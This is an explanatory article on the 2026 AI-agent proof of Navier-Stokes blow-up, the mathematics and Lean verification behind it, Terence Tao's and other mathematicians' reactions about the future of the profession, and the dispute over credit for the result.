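# Terence Tao's "existential crisis" and what human mathematicians will do after the Navier-Stokes proof

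## The Navier-Stokes problem and how AI solved it

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For decades, one of the most famous unanswered questions in mathematics was whether their solutions can break down, with some part of the fluid reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a proof that they can. A large team of AI agents had found the proof. Agents are programs that work on a task on their own, running code, reading sources and exchanging messages with other agents. The proof set off a debate about what human mathematicians will do if AI can settle such questions, and Terence Tao, one of the most prominent mathematicians, spoke of an "existential crisis" in the field.

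Research mathematicians work on open problems, which are precise questions that nobody has answered. A conjecture is a general statement that mathematicians believe or propose but have not proved. A proof is a chain of reasoning that leads from accepted starting points to the statement and covers every case at once, often infinitely many. A single case in which a general statement fails, called a counterexample, is enough to refute it. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five positive fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted this in 1966 with a counterexample they found by computer search, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Mathematicians also choose questions, invent definitions, simplify one another's arguments and teach.

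The Navier-Stokes problem has the same yes-or-no form. Mathematicians must either prove that the equations always give well-behaved solutions or, as Smithsonian Magazine put it, find one specific situation where they don't. A counterexample here is an entire flow rather than a line of arithmetic, and mathematicians must describe it exactly enough to prove what it does at every point and moment.

### The equations and the four Clay statements

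The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0.

The unknowns are u, the velocity of the fluid at each point and time, and p, the pressure. In the official description of the problem, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, Fefferman (2022) explains the first equation as Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration, for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the acceleration. Its first term, ∂u/∂t, is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point. The second, (u·∇)u, is the rate at which the parcel's velocity changes because it moves to where the flow is different, as when water speeds up as it enters a narrow stretch of river.

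The terms on the right are the forces. The term νΔu is internal friction. Δu measures how the velocity at a point differs from the velocity around it, and the viscosity ν sets how strongly the fluid evens out that difference (high for honey, low for water). The term −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure towards low. The last term, f, is the forcing, an outside force such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The condition div u = 0 makes the fluid incompressible, so as much flows out of any small region as flows in.

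Most of the difficulty comes from (u·∇)u, because the velocity appears in it twice. If the speed doubles everywhere, this term quadruples, while friction only doubles. Fast motion might therefore amplify itself faster than friction can slow it. If the speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time, mathematicians call this a blow-up, or singularity. The problem is whether this can happen to a flow that starts out smooth, meaning that neither the flow nor any of its derivatives has kinks or jumps.

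Mathematicians had partial answers. In two dimensions, there is no blow-up. In three dimensions, Fefferman notes, smooth solutions exist for all time if the initial velocity is small enough, and for a short time for any initial velocity. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions in a weaker, averaged sense always exist, but he could not show that they stay smooth. Later work limited the possible size of the set of singular points but did not rule them out.

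In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allocates $1 million to each. For Navier-Stokes, a proof of any one of four statements would do:

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What one must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth for ever |
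| B | A periodic box | None | The same |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | A smooth force allowed | For some smooth start and smooth force, no solution stays smooth for ever |
| D | A periodic box | A smooth force allowed | The same |

In a periodic box, the flow repeats in every direction. In open space, the initial velocity and the force must also fade quickly at great distances, and the total kinetic energy must remain bounded.

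A and C could both be true, so these statements do not form two pairs of opposites. Fluid flow might always stay smooth without an external force, yet break down under a suitably chosen one. Much of the later argument about OpenAI's result stems from the difference between these two cases.

### The September proof

Any flow satisfies the equation if the force f is defined as whatever is left over when the flow is put into it, as noted in OpenAI's written proof, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*. But a flow that reaches infinite speed ordinarily needs an infinite force, which C and D do not allow. The proof therefore needs a flow whose speed becomes infinite but whose infinite terms in the equation cancel one another, so that the leftover force stays smooth.

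Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians working in Madrid, had developed this approach. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (Tao, 2026) describes their strategy for an abstract equation N(u) = f, where N stands for everything in the law of motion except the outside force f. The strategy starts with a gentle flow u that already solves the equation with a smooth force, then adds a fine ripple v that emerges shortly before the intended blow-up time. Adding the ripple requires an extra force of N(u + v) − N(u), so v must be fairly large while keeping this difference close to zero. Repeating the step with ever finer ripples produces a singularity in the limit, but the extra forces are so small that their sum remains smooth.

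By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown that a version of the Euler equations (the frictionless case, ν = 0) can blow up in this way, but only with a rough force, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On 7 September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used AI heavily in published work showing that the Euler equations and two simpler models can blow up with a smooth force. OpenAI made its announcement about twelve hours later, and the two sides dispute whether it drew on this work.

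OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set groups of agents to work from 1 September, suggesting statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others. Nearly 100 agents first proved, in about 50 hours, that the Euler equations blow up with no outside force. The group that solved Navier-Stokes had around 10,000 agents running at once. It exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached its proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The written version is about 165 pages long.

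Its main theorem proves statement C. For every viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region and for a limited time, that moves a fluid initially at rest so that its kinetic energy stays bounded but its maximum speed grows without limit as time t approaches 1. No smooth solution with bounded energy can exist for all time with that initial state and force. Because the motion stays within a bounded region, it can also be repeated periodically in space, which proves statement D.

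The flow is a vortex that collapses to a point. When the time remaining is τ = 1 − t, the vortex's core has a radius of about τ^(1/2) and a height of about τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100, so the core becomes more slender as it shrinks to nothing. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and escapes along it in both directions. The fluid spins faster as it moves inwards, like a skater pulling in her arms. Friction carries part of the spin back out, but the inflow has the stronger effect, and the typical speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h).

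The fluid's speed can become infinite while its energy stays finite because so little fluid moves that fast. The volume of the core is about τ^(3/2 − h), and multiplying this by the square of the speed gives an energy of about τ^(1/2 − 3h), which tends to zero. Whenever the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times narrower, its speed rises slightly more than tenfold, and its energy falls nearly tenfold.

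The core obeys the equations well enough by itself. The hard part is the ring-shaped zone around it, where the core has to join a calmer outer flow. Joining them leaves a momentum imbalance that only an infinite force could correct, so the proof fills the zone with short-lived ripples called pulses. Each pulse starts with an exponentially small push and grows by drawing energy from the shear between neighbouring layers of fluid, until that shear shortens its wavelength so much that friction damps it out. The velocities in a pulse average to zero around the ring, but the pulse still transports momentum, because fluid moving outwards with surplus spin and fluid moving inwards with a deficit both shift spin outwards. Two families of pulses, in the right proportions, cancel the infinite part of the imbalance. Further corrections deal with the remaining errors, and the force still needed stays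 smooth through the moment of blow-up.

Friction plays an active part in this mechanism, as specialists had suspected. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* reported in June 2026 on a proof by Vlad Vicol and two colleagues that practically any blow-up of the Euler equations with symmetry about an axis disappears once friction is added. Vicol thought that if Navier-Stokes could blow up at all, it would be through some interplay between friction and flow. In OpenAI's vortex, radial friction stays as important as the transport of fluid up to the last instant, and the pulses break the symmetry about the axis.

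The result does not make aircraft less safe. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so a blow-up marks a place where the equations stop describing the fluid. Freiberger (2026) writes in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* that the result does not affect the situations in which engineers and forecasters use the equations.

### With and without a force

OpenAI had proved two of the four official statements, and yet some experts thought the question it had answered the lesser one. Most of them leave f out when they write down the problem, Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explained, on the assumption that it makes no difference to blow-up. What they wanted to know was whether a fluid can break down by its own motion. A proof that depends on an elaborately designed push does not tell them, and it leaves A and B exactly where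 they were. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, called the forced route a controversial loophole, though one that seemed to leave the proof eligible for the prize. (OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim it.)

"Loophole" is a little unfair to the result. Fefferman explicitly includes the force in his text, and he offers the four alternatives to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem. The force stays finite and smooth throughout, and the fluid's own motion produces the runaway growth. Still, a proof of C does not disprove A. In September it was also unclear whether anyone could remove the force from a method that relied on it so heavily, although Tao wrote on 7 September that experts now widely expected blow-up to be possible without a force.

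Alpöge and Buckmaster settled the problem on 20 November 2026, when they published a proof that the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations blow up with no outside force. They used a separate strategy rather than gradually removing the force from the September construction. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this strategy as one of the expected paths to the result. A computer first finds an approximate numerical solution that is discretely self-similar, meaning that the flow repeats its earlier pattern at a smaller scale and higher speed, in ever shorter intervals until the blow-up. Rigorous estimates then show that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. Thomas Hou and Guo Luo had made computer-assisted work of this general kind the dominant approach to such problems after their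 2013 study of an Euler blow-up in a cylinder, though Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had departed from it.

Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the November paper, which is 79 pages long and was written with much help from AI, covers both open space and the periodic box. It therefore refutes A and B, and it proves C and D again because zero force is smooth. On the same day, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu published a human-readable proof of unforced blow-up for the Euler equations.

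### What a Lean check guarantees

Both the September and the November results came with formal proofs, which are written so that a program such as Lean can check them. An ordinary written proof skips steps that an expert can fill in, and referees sometimes fail to notice a gap that nobody can fill. Lean rejects any step that does not follow from the definitions, the axioms and what has already been proved. It applies the same check whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and no matter how hard the proof is to read.

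In March 2026, Steve Shkoller of the University of California, Davis, posted a proof of more than 100 pages about a blow-up of the Euler equations. Scientific American expected that other mathematicians would need many months to verify it. OpenAI's proof was longer, but the company had a checked version within a day of finding it.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. People still have to do that, as Quanta Magazine points out, and it takes care. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* translates the four Clay statements into Lean and shows where such a translation can go wrong. For instance, where a function has no derivative, Lean by convention sets the derivative to zero. A jagged flow would then pass as incompressible at the very points where div u has no meaning, unless the statement separately requires smoothness,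 as DeepMind's does. The translators also had to add a condition on the pressure in the periodic box, which appears only in the errata to Fefferman's text.

The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) shows that in January 2026 a user named Tomas Skrivan looked up the formal statement of the Navier-Stokes problem that someone claiming a solution had relied on, and concluded that the statement was wrong. A faulty statement can turn a hard problem into an easy one. For example, smooth solutions always exist for a short time, so a version that asked only for a solution up to some unspecified moment would have been proved decades ago.

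This part of the job is manageable for OpenAI's theorem. The company's public files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contain formal proofs of C and D for every positive viscosity and of the unforced Euler result, with instructions for rebuilding them and running a separate checking program. A mathematician who wants to be sure of the result has to compare the definitions and the final statement with Fefferman's text, but can rely on the software instead of checking the 165 pages by hand. The check does not help anyone understand why the theorem is true.

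The Lean version of the November proof has roughly 600,000 lines. It assumes that a certain numerical profile, the approximate solution from which the argument starts, exists with the required properties. A separate computation has to supply that profile. When Faisal wrote on 21 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released the file containing it, so outsiders could then check every step from the profile to the blow-up but not the profile itself.

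## What Tao, Strogatz and Roney-Dougal said, and what "existential crisis" means

On 17 September 2026, nine days after OpenAI published its proof, the Paraguayan newspaper La Nación printed a Spanish-language report by Agence France-Presse (AFP) on what purpose mathematicians will serve if AI solves hard problems. In the report, *Crisis existencial* (2026), Tao told AFP that an existential crisis in his field had left him completely shaken.

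Tao is 51 and has worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, since he finished his doctorate at Princeton at 20. In 2006 he won the Fields Medal, which mathematicians often compare to a Nobel Prize, partly for proving with Ben Green that the primes contain evenly spaced runs of any length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. In 2014 he proved that an altered version of the Navier-Stokes equations, with an averaged form of the troublesome term (u·∇)u, can blow up. According to Allison (2026), in *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying*, his skill at explaining mathematics to outsiders has made him the profession's unofficial spokesman.

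### The other mathematicians in the AFP report

Steven Strogatz, a Cornell professor and popular mathematics author, was blunt about what AI can do. He told AFP that if "they" decided to study the questions he and his colleagues care about in their research, they could easily solve them. This is more unsettling than the claim that AI can solve a Millennium Prize Problem. A company may spend a fortune on a famous problem, but most mathematicians work on questions that only a few specialists know. If Strogatz is right, many of those questions remain open only because nobody has tried AI on them yet.

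Later evidence supports him, except for the word "easily". Leslie Ann Goldberg, a theoretical computer scientist at Oxford, did not believe that AI could solve major problems until she saw it do so at the end of July. In *Mathematics and AI* (2026), she reports that by late September single prompts had solved some difficult problems, including a few that she had tried without success. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 350 findings from nearly every subfield. Some mathematicians who had been close to solving problems after years of work were beaten in an instant, according to Bumiller (2026), in *Why One of the World’s Greatest Mathematicians Is on a ‘War Footing’*. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or advanced roughly one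 in ten, so it made no progress on most of them, at least on a first attempt.

Strogatz had seen something like this coming. In December 2018 he wrote an essay for the New York Times about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and then beat the strongest conventional chess program. He imagined a descendant of AlphaZero that did mathematics and science. At first its elegant proofs would give people new insight. Later the machines would outrun them, and people could only check the answers without understanding why they were right. OpenAI's proof went more or less straight to that later stage, since Lean could confirm it within a day, long before mathematicians had absorbed it. (In July 2026 Strogatz also co-hosted a panel on what mathematicians value in their work, which Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) recorded.)

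Antonio Auffinger of Northwestern University told AFP that only a year earlier, even the most advanced models constantly made things up in their reasoning, but that they can now build long chains of argument without going astray. He still expects mathematicians to keep an important role even if AI could answer every question, because someone has to formulate the questions that will help society.

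AFP also recalled that Elon Musk, whose company develops the AI model Grok, predicted in January 2026 that AI would crush mathematics within a year and that the subject would become utterly trivial for it. He judged the speed well, but the September proof was hardly trivial. It took computing power worth millions of dollars, according to La Nación's *Destructivo para la disciplina* (2026), an earlier AFP report.

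The remaining speakers discussed how much of the achievement belonged to AI. Benjamin Antieau, also of Northwestern, was stunned by the result but pointed out that OpenAI's agents followed an approach mathematicians had been developing for years. Anima Anandkumar of the California Institute of Technology said that OpenAI had arguably relied on people more than her own team had. Her team had used AI to settle a question about the Euler equations without relying on earlier work. It used a physics-informed neural network, which combines data with the laws of physics and works differently from a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude.

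Anandkumar added that designing such a network and making it work takes much human creativity. She expects that people will continue to be able to do things AI cannot. In her example, however, the creativity goes into building the tool rather than into the mathematics, which would do little to reassure someone who has spent a career proving theorems by hand.

Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University accepted that AI widens what mathematicians can prove, but thought it does not widen the range of ideas they can explore. He saw no creative leap that brought anything new to mathematics. The September proof fits his description fairly well, because its overall strategy came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But one proof with a borrowed strategy cannot show what AI can invent in general.

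Colva Roney-Dougal, who works on group theory (the mathematics of symmetry) at the University of St Andrews, also took part in the wider discussion. La Nación's version of the AFP report does not quote her.

### Jobs, purpose and working habits

People who speak of an existential crisis in mathematics may mean that mathematicians will lose their jobs, that the field will lose its purpose, or that its usual practices will stop working. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a university could keep all its mathematics lecturers because engineers still need calculus, even if everyone had stopped seeing a point in research.

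Fear for jobs was already widespread before the Navier-Stokes proof. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post article, describes a meeting in early August at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, where leading mathematicians discussed what would be left for human experts if AI overtook them. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argued that month that the worry was misplaced, at least in the short term, because AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. The Navier-Stokes proof undercut that argument a few weeks later.

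In a guest post on Tao's blog, *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Po-Shen Loh (2026), a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a different reason to expect the jobs to survive. He agrees that the existential crisis has reached mathematics, but concludes that there will be too few people for all the jobs that need doing, and he extends this reasoning to every industry. Even if he is right about the economy as a whole, that does not mean anyone will pay for research in pure mathematics. People trained as mathematicians might find plenty of work that involves no mathematics.

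Another guest post, by two philosophers, is about loss of purpose. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. They quote Buckmaster, who called the Navier-Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Mathematics can't be solved in the way a game can. A game is solved when researchers know the outcome of perfect play from the opening position. They have solved draughts, which ends in a draw, but not chess or Go, although programs play both better than any person. AI could likewise become better than every person at proving theorems, but no single result would complete mathematics, and each theorem leaves room for further questions. If the field loses its purpose, it will be because people see no point in their own share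 of the work, even though the subject continues.

In Goldberg's explanation of the crisis, mathematicians had never clearly stated their fundamental purpose, and AI now forces them to do so. Most people who call themselves pure mathematicians remain convinced that human understanding of mathematics is good for the world. Goldberg fears that the way the profession evaluates its members, combined with very powerful tools, could leave no room for the young people who would otherwise lead the field in 20 years.

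Suppose a young mathematician solves a well-known open problem. Until recently, her colleagues could infer that she understood the area deeply, had found a method that others could use and would probably do good work again. If she could have got the same solution by prompting an AI, they can infer much less. The habit of rewarding people who solve hard problems then no longer reliably selects for the qualities the profession wanted.

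Tao's remarks suggest that he mainly meant this breakdown of working habits. In comments on Mastodon quoted by AFP, he wrote that a model works only toward the goal. It solves the problem, but without the lessons, new perspectives, collaborations and new goals that were by-products of the old way of working. A group that spent ten years on Navier-Stokes would have produced many of these even if it had never found a proof. He told the New York Times that there were "no rules any more". The newsletter Ultracold, summarising an interview with him, similarly described a deep crisis of practices and values.

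He is less worried about his own job. He has had tenure since he was 24, and he told Bumiller that AI threatens senior academics like himself less than people who are starting out. Beginners could certainly lose jobs as working habits fail. He also doesn't talk as though mathematics had lost its point. In a New Scientist interview quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, he urges mathematicians to come together and reimagine what it means to be one, and says they need not passively accept changes from outside.

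### From "co-pilot" to everyday tool

Tao was already one of the best-known advocates of AI in mathematics when he took this position. In June 2024 he predicted in an interview with Scientific American that AI would become mathematicians' "co-pilot". Mathematicians would still decide what to prove and how, but they would explain the proof to the software, which would translate it into Lean as they went. That September, Tao compared working with OpenAI's o1, then its latest model, to supervising a mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student.

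His enthusiasm had a lot to do with collaboration. He treated working with others as a main way to find new ideas, according to Quanta Magazine, and software such as Lean made it possible on a much larger scale. The magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how people break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together. Because a program checks that every piece is correct, they do not have to know or trust one another.

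Tao's Equational Theories Project, which he started in 2024, shows how this works. Volunteers and automated provers worked out which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x·y = y·x, imply which others, and Lean checked every answer. There were about 22 million questions, far too many for anyone to study one at a time.

By March 2026 Tao considered AI ready for everyday use in research. On 27 March he and Tanya Klowden published a paper on AI, philosophy and mathematics (Klowden and Tao, 2026), which defines AI broadly as a range of computer tools for increasingly complex cognitive tasks. They argue that because these tools continue a long history of human inventions for creating, organising and spreading ideas, their development should remain centred on people. The argument relies heavily on that inference. The loom was also a human invention, but that did not guarantee that its owners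 would use it to benefit weavers. The paper is more convincing about what the tools should be for than about how companies will use them.

Klowden and Tao did see the dangers of AI. They contrast its contribution to Nobel-winning research in the physical sciences with fears in the humanities that machine-written text could destroy their field. Translation software has opened up cultural exchange, they note, but a flood of deepfakes and poor machine-made text has come with it. They say AI quickly went from a novelty to a vital resource and then, in some cases, to "a present existential threat". Tao had therefore used the word "existential" about AI nearly six months before he spoke to AFP.

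In April he was still excited. He told Quanta Magazine for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians had always studied one problem at a time, but AI would let them attack thousands at once and collect statistics on the results, such as how often a method works. He also expected many institutional and cultural changes. Nobody the magazine's reporter interviewed thought AI would replace mathematicians.

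Tao predicted that teams of people and AI would dominate mathematics for a long time. The evidence since then is mixed. For the September proof, OpenAI's staff supplied the problem and the computers, and AFP observed that the company's approach differs from earlier uses of AI because it hands control to the AI. But two mathematicians who relied heavily on AI produced the unforced blow-up in November, which is much closer to the teamwork Tao had in mind.

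### The "working hypothesis" of July 2026

AI had improved again by the summer. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard University to mark AI systems' answers to ten difficult problems for an effort named First Proof. Johnson (2026) reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that four systems together received passing grades on seven of the ten problems. Experts could read this result as a sign that AI would soon do most research or as proof that it still failed on three problems in ten.

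Tao avoided that quarrel in his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, the profession's largest meeting, in Philadelphia in July. He adopted a "working hypothesis" that AI will do much of research-level mathematics, and asked what should follow. Someone who doubts the hypothesis can still examine its consequences. Mathematicians are used to reasoning this way. Number theorists spent much of the twentieth century proving theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ..." without knowing whether it was.

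Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) gives the lecture's main conclusion, that mathematicians have to start asking philosophical questions about their field's goals and values. As long as correct proofs are scarce and only people can produce them, a mathematician can spend a whole career finding more of them without saying what they are for. If AI can supply them in quantity, their scarcity no longer justifies the work. Anyone who wants something besides correct proofs, such as understanding or trained students, has to say so, because the proofs may come without it.

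The weak point of the hypothesis is the vague word "much". If AI did half of all research-level mathematics, people could specialise in the other half, and the profession might change no more than it did when computers took over numerical calculation, but people would not have that option if AI did nearly everything. The hypothesis also leaves out who controls the systems and how fast they release results, which account for much of Tao's later alarm. It was still a good way to start the discussion in July. Less than two months later, mathematicians who had thought the assumption far-fetched had to take it seriously.

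### The comparison with the 1920s

In the lecture, Tao compared the present situation with the 1920s dispute over the foundations of mathematics. Goldberg independently made the same comparison when she called the situation the biggest crisis in mathematics since the end of Hilbert's program.

The older dispute began with contradictions in set theory. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If it is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is. Mathematicians had to decide which kinds of reasoning were safe. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer held that mathematics is a mental activity and that an object exists only if someone can construct it. He therefore rejected the rule that every statement about an infinite collection is either true or false. Rejecting that rule would have invalidated many accepted proofs,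 including those that show something exists by assuming it doesn't and deriving a contradiction.

David Hilbert, the leading mathematician in Germany, wanted to keep those proofs. He proposed to write all of mathematics in a formal language with explicit rules, then prove by elementary means that the rules could never produce a contradiction. The quarrel became bitter, and in 1928 Hilbert had Brouwer removed from the editorial board of a leading journal. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, which made Hilbert's original aim unattainable. Most mathematicians settled on standard axioms for sets, kept the old logic and continued their research.

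The comparison holds in one important respect, which is that both times mathematicians had to discuss openly what their subject is, after long being able to take it for granted. The positions also look similar. Lean fulfils the part of Hilbert's program that Gödel did not rule out, the idea that a proof can be established by mechanically checking it against explicit rules. Tao's objection that a solved problem may leave people with no lessons or new perspectives is closer to Brouwer's belief that mathematics happens in minds, although Tao does not dispute Hilbert's logic.

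In other respects the two crises differ a great deal. In the 1920s mathematicians argued about which proofs were valid, whereas today nearly the only thing everyone agrees on is that a proof checked by Lean is valid. The earlier dispute also came from within the profession, and a theorem did much to end it. Now companies outside the profession determine the pace of change, and mathematicians can't settle questions such as whom a university should appoint by proving a theorem.

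The two crises differ most in their effect on daily work. A young mathematician in 1925 could study differential equations and find a post without an opinion on Brouwer, but a doctoral student in 2026 whose problem is suddenly solved cannot ignore what has happened. The foundations dispute is therefore a good guide to the philosophical side of Tao's crisis but a poor one to its practical side. The comparison may also be too comforting, because the 1920s dispute left mathematicians with a new field, mathematical logic, from which the theory of computation grew, and nobody had to give up a career for it.

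### After the Navier-Stokes proof

Tao began to voice alarm publicly shortly before OpenAI's announcement, warning on Mastodon on 3 September that a mostly AI-generated solution of Navier-Stokes might spoil the problem as a source of further advances (Tao, 2026). The next day, when OpenAI's agents were already working on Navier-Stokes, Lausson (2026) reported in *Pour le salut de la discipline, des problèmes de maths* that Tao had proposed putting some kinds of problem off limits to AI to protect the ecosystem that produces future mathematicians.

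A few days after the announcement, Tao told Bumiller at a workshop in Los Angeles that he was "on a war footing". He was doing very little mathematics. He said that events that would have astonished him a year earlier now left him numb, and he wondered whether the shock would come later. By this time, 25 winners of the Fields Medal had warned that AI could be destructive to mathematical research. The New York Times published the interview on 16 October, ten days after OpenAI released its hundreds of further results.

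In November the New Yorker ran a long profile of Tao by Rivka Galchen, which Fitzgerald (2026) recommended to readers of the website Longreads in *The Year Math Changed Forever*. Vladimir Gubailovsky, summarising the profile for the Russian magazine TechInsider, wrote that Tao had turned from a restrained optimist into one of the most alarmed mathematicians. That fairly describes his mood, but his aims changed less. In March he wanted AI development to remain centred on people, and in September he wanted AI to serve mathematicians instead of replacing them. In between, he learned that a company could solve a central problem of his field in four days without sharing that aim.

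By mid-November Tao had moved on to proposals, and in a talk at Harvard he called for "maths 2.0", according to Lausson (2026) in *Les mathématiques sont infinies*. AI now produces proofs faster than people can understand them, so he wants the profession to judge mathematicians at the blackboard rather than by how many problems they solve. Someone can publish a proof obtained from AI without understanding it, but explaining it to colleagues and answering their questions is much harder.

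## How much of the work AI does without mathematicians

The predictions that mathematicians' work will end hold only if AI can find proofs by itself. Whether it can depends on which part of the work one means. When Lander and Parkin refuted Euler's conjecture in 1966, their computer did nearly all the searching, but it did not work autonomously, because they had picked the conjecture, decided to look for a counterexample and told the computer how to search.

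Lauren Williams of Harvard University helps run First Proof, a test of AI on unpublished research questions. In a New York Times interview reprinted in The Star as *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, she divides research into coming up with a big question, developing a framework that breaks it into smaller ones, and answering those with proofs. To judge AI, it helps to divide the work slightly more finely into choosing a problem, supplying a method (the main idea for attacking it), searching for a proof that carries the method through, checking the proof, and writing it up.

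In this debate, AI work counts as autonomous if people supply the problem but not the ideas for the solution. Whether work qualifies therefore depends mostly on who supplied the method, which is also the hardest part to observe. An idea can reach a model through a prompt, a paper it reads while working, or its training data.

### What OpenAI's staff did for the Navier-Stokes proof

OpenAI chose the problem because of a rumour. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that the company's researchers heard on 1 September that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize Problems, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, later wrote that "we were curious if ours could do it too". Even a vague rumour like this is useful, because a problem that no one has solved in 90 years may be out of reach, and hearing that a rival has just solved it makes an expensive attempt seem much more worthwhile.

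OpenAI's announcement describes several decisions the staff then made. They set agents to work on every open Millennium Prize Problem and on some easier questions. When the agents solved the unforced Euler problem, the staff judged Navier-Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They switched to a further-trained version of the model during the work. They also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and pass them on to others. The group that found the proof had received such insights. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Metz quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts, who compared the staff to a bumble bee carrying bits of information between groups.

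Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research, had told Alpöge in a message that the model produced the proof "with very little human input". TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that he also said his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not meaningfully contribute to the mathematics. If so, the staff acted like the director of a large laboratory who cannot follow every experiment but can see which team should get more money. That is still help, even if it involves no mathematics. Agents left alone with statement C might have found the proof anyway, but nobody has shown that they would.

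OpenAI also supplied a lot of computing. The agents working on Navier-Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write. According to Live Science, OpenAI's representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

### The dispute over credit

Nobody denies that the basic strategy came from people. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), published two days after the announcement, says the solution follows a strategy closely related to one by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI's proof cites. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they had access to published work. People disagree about whether OpenAI's system also benefited from the unpublished work of Buckmaster and Alpöge.

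According to Scientific American, the two had taken up the forcing strategy about a year earlier, with the help of AI models, and made slow progress until they obtained their forced Euler result on 15 August. They put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else who was trying to reach the Clay problem through a smooth force, so when OpenAI staff told him that they had a "forced" result, he took the word as "a bright red flag". He says they first told him that the model had simply received the problem statement, and that he learned only during the call that a whole team had been trying several approaches. He also says that OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about his work had reached the company. When he asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions, he got no answer. But he added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used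 the pair's data, and that he was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before publication. It had suggested all four Clay statements to different groups, so some agents would have worked with a force in any case. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said at a press briefing that the agents had solved the Euler problem by totally different means from the pair, though the Navier-Stokes proof used a similar method to theirs.

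In its announcement, OpenAI said that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products, which included Codex, was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it did not rule this out. Within a day, the company told the New York Times that Buckmaster's prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months include the breakthrough of 15 August but not the project's earlier drafts.

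TNW lists the facts that would help settle the matter: which products and payment plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on data from them, and whether OpenAI will release its agents' logs. Neither account has been independently tested, and Buckmaster has called for an investigation.

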